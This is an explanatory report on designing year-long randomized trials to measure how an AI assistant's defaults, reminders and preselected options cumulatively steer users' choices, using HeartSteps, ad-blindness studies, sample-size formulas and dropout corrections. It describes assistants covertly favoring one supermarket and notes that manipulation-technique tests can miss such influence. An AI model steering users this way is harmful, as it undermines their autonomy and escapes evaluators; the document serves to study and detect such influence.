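| Redrawn | Favors an option chosen by a new coin flip for each decision |
| Neutral | Presents both options in random order and favors neither |
| Withdrawal | Same as the fixed group for nine months, then stops working |
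| Holdout | Isn't available for the first nine months |

The comparison between the fixed and redrawn groups adapts a method that Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) used at Google to study whether people learn to ignore search ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they describe showing one group a changed set of ads for months. Each day, they also showed the changed ads to a newly drawn group of people who had almost always seen the usual ones. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so a difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen before.

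In the assistant trial, researchers can likewise take the people whose assistant favors supermarket A today and compare those whose assistant has always favored A with those whose assistant has switched back and forth. If the first group chooses A more often, the months of consistent pushing have had an effect in addition to the effect of today's push.

The table gives invented results for month nine. The "new users" are half of the holdout group, who get a redrawn assistant that month. The other half continue without one, as a comparison for the rest of the year.

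| Group | Chose A when the assistant favored A | Chose A when it favored B | Contrast in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, redrawn | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| Redrawn since the start | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| Fixed since the start | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Withdrawal, after the assistant stops | 56% | 46% | 10 |

A single-session test would have found the 10 points in the first row. Nine months of use add 6 points even when the assistant has no consistent preference, which suggests that people have come to rely on it more. Consistent pushing toward one option adds another 14. In the withdrawal group, people whose assistant used to favor A still choose A 10 points more often than people whose assistant used to favor B, even after the pushing has stopped.

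The withdrawal group can also reveal dependence. If its members forget more bills and appointments than people who never had the assistant, they have probably given up their own ways of remembering.

Using part of the holdout group as new users is better than waiting for ordinary newcomers. People who sign up in month nine may differ from those who signed up at the start, whereas the trial assigned people to the holdout group at random.

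People in the redrawn group may notice that their assistant keeps changing its behavior and trust it less. That would make the 16 too low and the 14 too high. Hohnhold and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing each day's group from a very large pool. A company with enough users could do the same by having the neutral assistant favor an option on a few random days a year.

The neutral group shows whether the 30 points come equally from both directions or mostly from one.

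### Micro-randomized trials

Researchers can measure the influence that builds up over months by comparing the groups. To measure the immediate effect of each prompt, they can add a micro-randomized trial, which repeatedly randomizes whether each person receives a prompt.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk more, is the best-known example. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports its first trial, which ran for 42 days with 44 people. Five times a day, at times each person had picked, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion, with a 60% chance of sending one. Half of the suggestions proposed a short walk, and half proposed a brief movement such as stretching. The app never sent one when the person seemed to be driving. The outcome was the number of steps the person took in the 30 minutes after each decision.

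Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, define the effect that such a trial estimates. In simplified form, it is:

β(t) = E[Y(earlier prompts, prompt at t) − Y(earlier prompts, no prompt at t)]

Y is the number of steps in the half hour after moment t, and E is the average over everyone who could have received a prompt at that moment. "Earlier prompts" are those the app had already sent each person. Because chance decides who gets a prompt, researchers can estimate the effect by comparing steps after a prompt with steps when the app sent none. They usually also adjust for how much people walked just beforehand, which reduces noise.

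*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports that a suggestion added an average of 35 steps to a usual 253, or 14% (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to stretch or stand up had no detectable effect.

The average hides a steep decline. Qian and colleagues analyzed 37 of the participants and fitted this line, where d is the number of days since the start:

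effect = e^(0.507 − 0.018d) − 1

The line fitted to the HeartSteps data gives a 66% increase in steps on the first day and 16% by day 20. It reaches zero after about four weeks and then turns negative, though this may only be because a straight line on this scale fits the last two weeks badly. A one-day test of HeartSteps would have overstated its average effect nearly fivefold.

### Why the effects of single prompts can't simply be added up

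If everyone had been available at all 210 moments, the app would have sent each person about 126 suggestions. If each one added 35 steps, the total would be about 4,400 extra steps over six weeks, or 105 a day. The real total could be much lower or higher.

It would be lower if people who walked after a suggestion then walked less at other times, as Qian and colleagues note.

The 35-step effect also depends on how many prompts people were already getting. Qian and colleagues compare sending one prompt every other day with sending four a day. On the busier schedule, people may be so tired of the app that one more prompt does nothing. So we can't assume that an assistant that sent ten times as many prompts as HeartSteps would have ten times the effect.

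The total effect of prompts would be higher if they built a habit. A micro-randomized trial can't detect a habit on its own, because the moments without a prompt also come after weeks of earlier prompts. Suppose people take 250 steps per half hour without the app, and a prompt initially raises this to 290. By week six, a prompt adds only 5 steps. People may have started ignoring the prompts, or they may have formed a habit of walking more even without one.

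| By week six | Steps after a prompt | Steps without a prompt | Effect of a prompt | Average gain over a holdout group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People ignore the prompts | 255 | 250 | 5 | 3 |
| People have formed a habit | 290 | 285 | 5 | 38 |

The micro-randomized result is the same in both rows, but the app has almost no influence in one and a lot in the other. HeartSteps had no group without prompts, so the decline in its prompts' measured effect is consistent with either explanation. An evaluation of an assistant therefore needs to randomize both whether each prompt is sent and whether a person gets prompts at all.

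### What changes without any influence

The evaluation needs a control group, because people's behavior can change between week one and week six for other reasons. In Google's trial of Fitbit notifications, Lee and colleagues found that the control group, which got no notifications, went from about 5,600 steps a day to 6,050 in the first month. The trial began in late winter, so warmer weather may have contributed, and joining an exercise study may itself make people walk more. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the notifications with that increase.

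Opinions are unstable too. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but one was written by a person and appeared in both rounds. The researchers didn't know they would see it twice.

Their ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a 10-point scale. The 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance. Individual ratings were so unstable that Zhang and colleagues calculated one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

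Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues had tuned the AI system to the first set of ratings. Its new ideas seemed to score better, but the gain disappeared once they allowed for the change in how people rated the unchanged idea. A company that asked users what they thought of two supermarkets in January and again in June could similarly wrongly conclude that its assistant had changed their minds. If the holdout group's opinions changed just as much, the assistant wasn't the cause.

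Because individual ratings are noisy, the trial can show that an assistant changed a group's choices, but usually not that it changed a particular person's.

### What to measure

The main outcome is how often people choose the option their assistant favors. It should include decisions made without the assistant, such as what to buy in a supermarket. Otherwise, researchers could conclude that people's habits had changed when they had only changed which purchases they made through the assistant.

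Researchers should also measure totals over the whole period, such as the share of a year's grocery spending that goes to supermarket A, because these show whether people later offset the assistant's influence. If the assistant moves someone's Tuesday order to A and the person then does Saturday's shopping at B to make up for it, A's share for the year won't change.

An evaluation should count opt-outs separately, including muted reminders, reversed defaults and deleted accounts. Few opt-outs could mean that people like the assistant or that they haven't noticed what it is doing, so the count is hard to interpret on its own.

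Near the end of the study, all participants, including those who stopped using the assistant months earlier, should make the same set of choices without it, on an ordinary web page with nothing preselected. This shows whether the assistant has changed what people want or only what they do while they are using it.

Finally, researchers should find out whether people could tell which supermarket the assistant favored. The simplest way is to explain that it may have favored one and ask people to guess which. If 56% guess correctly, the usual correction for chance gives only about 12% (2 × 0.56 − 1) who know.

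The question has to come last because it alerts people to the influence. It should also be short, and researchers may need to pay people to answer it. Only 26.7% of participants in Google's trial completed the final survey, and people who answer may be more attentive to their assistant than people who don't.

### How many people the trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is:

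n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who act in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

Suppose that 17.5% of the control group act, about the same as in the government nudge trials, and that the assistant raises this by their average effect of 1.4 percentage points:

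7.84 × (0.175 × 0.825 + 0.189 × 0.811) / 0.014² ≈ 11,900

The trial therefore needs about 12,000 people per group. A trial with 1,000 per group would very probably miss an effect of this size, and a company could then report that it had found no significant influence.

An evaluation needs fewer people if it compares two groups that the assistant pushes in opposite directions. Suppose people would otherwise split evenly between two supermarkets, A and B, and the assistant can shift the share choosing A by 1.4 points in either direction. Comparing a group pushed toward A with a neutral group would take about 20,000 people per group. Comparing a group pushed toward A with one pushed toward B doubles the difference to 2.8 points, so about 5,000 people per group are enough.

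Detecting accumulation takes more people because researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own error. To show that the contrast is 2.8 points larger in the fixed group than in the redrawn group, they need about 10,000 people for each combination of group and favored option, or 40,000 in all. A large company could easily run a study this large, but few university researchers could.

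### Repeated decisions and shared accounts

Measuring many decisions per person helps, though less than it might seem, because someone who prefers supermarket A will keep choosing it. If ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions, averaging m decisions multiplies the number of people needed by:

[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

With ρ = 0.2, averaging ten decisions per person lowers the 5,000 to 1,400, and averaging 50 lowers it to 1,080. It stays above 1,000 however many decisions researchers record. Each average should cover a short period, such as a month, because averaging over the whole year would hide any growth.

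Redrawn preferences and micro-randomized prompts avoid much of this limit because they allow each person to be compared with themselves, which the fixed group does not. Such comparisons let HeartSteps detect a decline with only 37 people.

People who live or work together may have to share an assignment. If one partner's assistant favors supermarket A and the other's favors B, the partners will influence each other's shopping and the measured effect will be too small. Assigning whole workplaces solves this but requires more people, because colleagues tend to be alike. With 20 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, from 5,000 to 9,750.

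Each person also has to stay in the same group throughout the trial. Web experiments often identify people by a cookie, a small file in the browser, and *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists unstable cookies among the main problems with long trials. Someone who deletes the file may return as a new user in a different group. An assistant with user accounts can avoid this by assigning each account to a group.

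People can still receive something different from what the researchers intended. In the first Pandora trial, the heaviest schedule had room for 12 ads an hour and the lightest for three, but listeners in the heaviest group heard only a little over twice as many ads as those in the lightest. Pandora often had no suitable ad to fill a slot, and the schedule applied only on phones and tablets. An assistant's developers should record whether each default and reminder reaches the user.

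The records can't replace the randomization. When Goli, Huang and colleagues compared listeners who happened to hear more ads with those who happened to hear fewer, more ads seemed to lead to fewer paid subscriptions. Their randomized experiment showed that more ads actually led to more paid subscriptions.

### People who leave

If only 57% of people end up in the analysis, as in Google's Fitbit trial, a trial that needs 5,000 people per group has to recruit about 8,800 per group. The bigger problem is that those who leave differ from those who stay, and recruiting more people doesn't solve it.

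If users who dislike being pushed quit, the results can look exactly like influence building up. Suppose 70% of users follow their assistant's preference 60% of the time, and the other 30% dislike being pushed and follow it only 50% of the time, which is chance. On average, users follow the preference 57% of the time and go against it 43% of the time, a contrast of 14 points. If everyone in the second group quits by month six, the contrast among the remaining users is 20 points, even though nobody has become easier to influence.

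The remedy for dropout is an intention-to-treat analysis, which means collecting final choices even from people who have quit. Statistical methods can compensate for some missing data. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) develops one for missing step counts, applies it to HeartSteps, and again finds an effect that fades. These methods work only if the available data can explain why the rest are missing. Researchers will have little such data on a user who moves to a competitor's assistant without telling them.

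Long trials make this harder. HeartSteps II, a later version, ran for a year. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analyzed ten of its participants, chosen partly because less than 40% of their key data were missing. That choice was reasonable for a detailed model of individual behavior, but data from ten unusually diligent people can't show how a typical user responds over a year.

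Being in the holdout group may itself lead people to drop out. Lee and colleagues think their control group withdrew more often because people who never got a message could guess which group they were in. Some holdout users will also turn to another company's assistant. If 20% do, and it affects them as much as the tested assistant would, the trial will measure only 80% of the true effect and need about 56% more people to detect it.

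### What simulated users can do

A year-long trial with tens of thousands of people is expensive, so developers may be tempted to test their assistant on simulated users, which are language models told to act like people.

Simulated users are good for finding faults before a human trial begins. Developers can run thousands of conversations overnight to check that the assistant favors the option it was assigned, that the neutral version really is neutral, and that no version makes dangerous suggestions. They can also compare many designs and take only the most influential to the trial.

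Another kind of simulation starts with data from real people. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, the developers of HeartSteps used a "digital twin" to help improve the app between trials. If the next trial resembles the last one, a digital twin can help researchers decide details such as how often to send prompts.

Neither kind of simulated user can show how large an effect on people would be. In the shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues, AI agents often responded three to ten times as strongly as people who faced the same choices. That range is too wide for a reliable correction factor. If an assistant shifts simulated users by 30 percentage points, the effect on people could be from 3 to 10 points. A trial would need about 4,350 people per group to detect a 3-point effect, but about 385 to detect a 10-point effect.

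Simulations are even less informative about accumulation. In one experiment, Cherep and colleagues gave the agents a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." That doesn't indicate how quickly someone gets bored with reminders or stops keeping their own calendar. A developer who wants to simulate a year has to assume how much carries over from week to week, and the simulation will return that assumption as its result.

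### What companies test now

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is one of the most extensive evaluations of manipulation. It covers public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how much a conversation changes what people believe and do (efficacy) and how often the model uses manipulative techniques (propensity). Some of the choices participants made had real stakes for them. Google included earlier results in its documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, so this kind of testing has already been part of a model release.

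The paper presents its realism, range of settings and variety of measures as advances on earlier work, but not repeated exposure. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice followed people for weeks after a single 20-minute conversation. Neither design can show the effect of many conversations.

Measures of propensity would also miss much of what an assistant can do with defaults and reminders. Preselecting a supermarket involves no lie, threat or appeal to guilt, and omitting a reminder leaves no message to assess. A model could therefore score zero for manipulative techniques and still determine where most of its users shop.

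The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models and assess serious risks from them. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of those risks. The code doesn't prescribe a particular manipulation test or a minimum length of exposure, so a company could probably meet its commitments with single-session tests.

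### Consent and debriefing

Researchers running a trial of hidden influence can't tell participants everything in advance, but they can tell them enough to make a real choice. In the consent form, they can state that for the next year the assistant may favor some options over others for research purposes, name the kinds of decisions involved, and explain that participants will learn the details at the end. Participants should be able to exclude any kind of decision or leave at any time. The trial should exclude children and any decisions about medicine, voting or large sums of money.

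This warning may make people more careful than ordinary users, so the trial could underestimate an assistant's influence. Researchers can estimate how much by randomly giving some participants a more prominent warning. If the added prominence makes little difference to what participants do, the original warning probably has little effect too.

Consent given once may not be enough for a study that lasts a year. Reminding participants every few months that the study is still running would take little effort, and researchers could vary the timing at random to see whether the reminders weaken the effect being measured.

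At the end, each participant should get a list of what the assistant favored and how often they chose it, and a simple way to undo any setting still in place. The number of people who undo something is also a useful result. If most people keep shopping at supermarket A after learning why they started, they may not mind, or they may just not have got around to changing it. Asking them to choose again would show which explanation is right.

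### Stopping rules and thresholds

The researchers should decide before the trial starts what would make them end it early. For one person, that might be more than $50 in extra spending or a missed bill. For the whole trial, it might be a clear rise in missed appointments in the withdrawal group. Someone outside the company should check the results every month and have the power to stop the trial.

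Checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of 12 monthly checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 20%. It would be 46% if the checks were independent, but each includes all the earlier data. Researchers can set a stricter threshold for each check to bring the overall risk back to 5%. For signs of harm, they might prefer to accept more false alarms, because stopping too soon is a less serious mistake than continuing too long.

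The company should also commit in advance to what counts as too much influence. Suppose it decides that, after people lose the assistant, their choices should differ by no more than 5 percentage points depending on which option it used to favor. The assistant should pass only if the top of the 95% confidence interval for that difference is below 5. A result that merely isn't statistically significant shouldn't count as a pass. A small trial might estimate the difference at 2 points, with an interval from −6 to 10. That isn't significantly different from zero, but it is consistent with twice the permitted influence.

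This rule gives the company a reason to run a large trial. An assistant with no lasting influence has an 80% chance of passing if about 1,570 people are pushed toward each option. With 200 people per option, the interval would extend nearly 10 points on either side of the estimate, so the same assistant would fail about 83% of the time.

The 5-point threshold is a value judgment, so a larger sample can't settle whether it is right. When users are choosing between supermarkets, a shift of 5 points may be acceptable to them but worth a lot of money to the shop that gains. Publishing the threshold before the trial starts would at least prevent the company from picking one that its assistant has already met.
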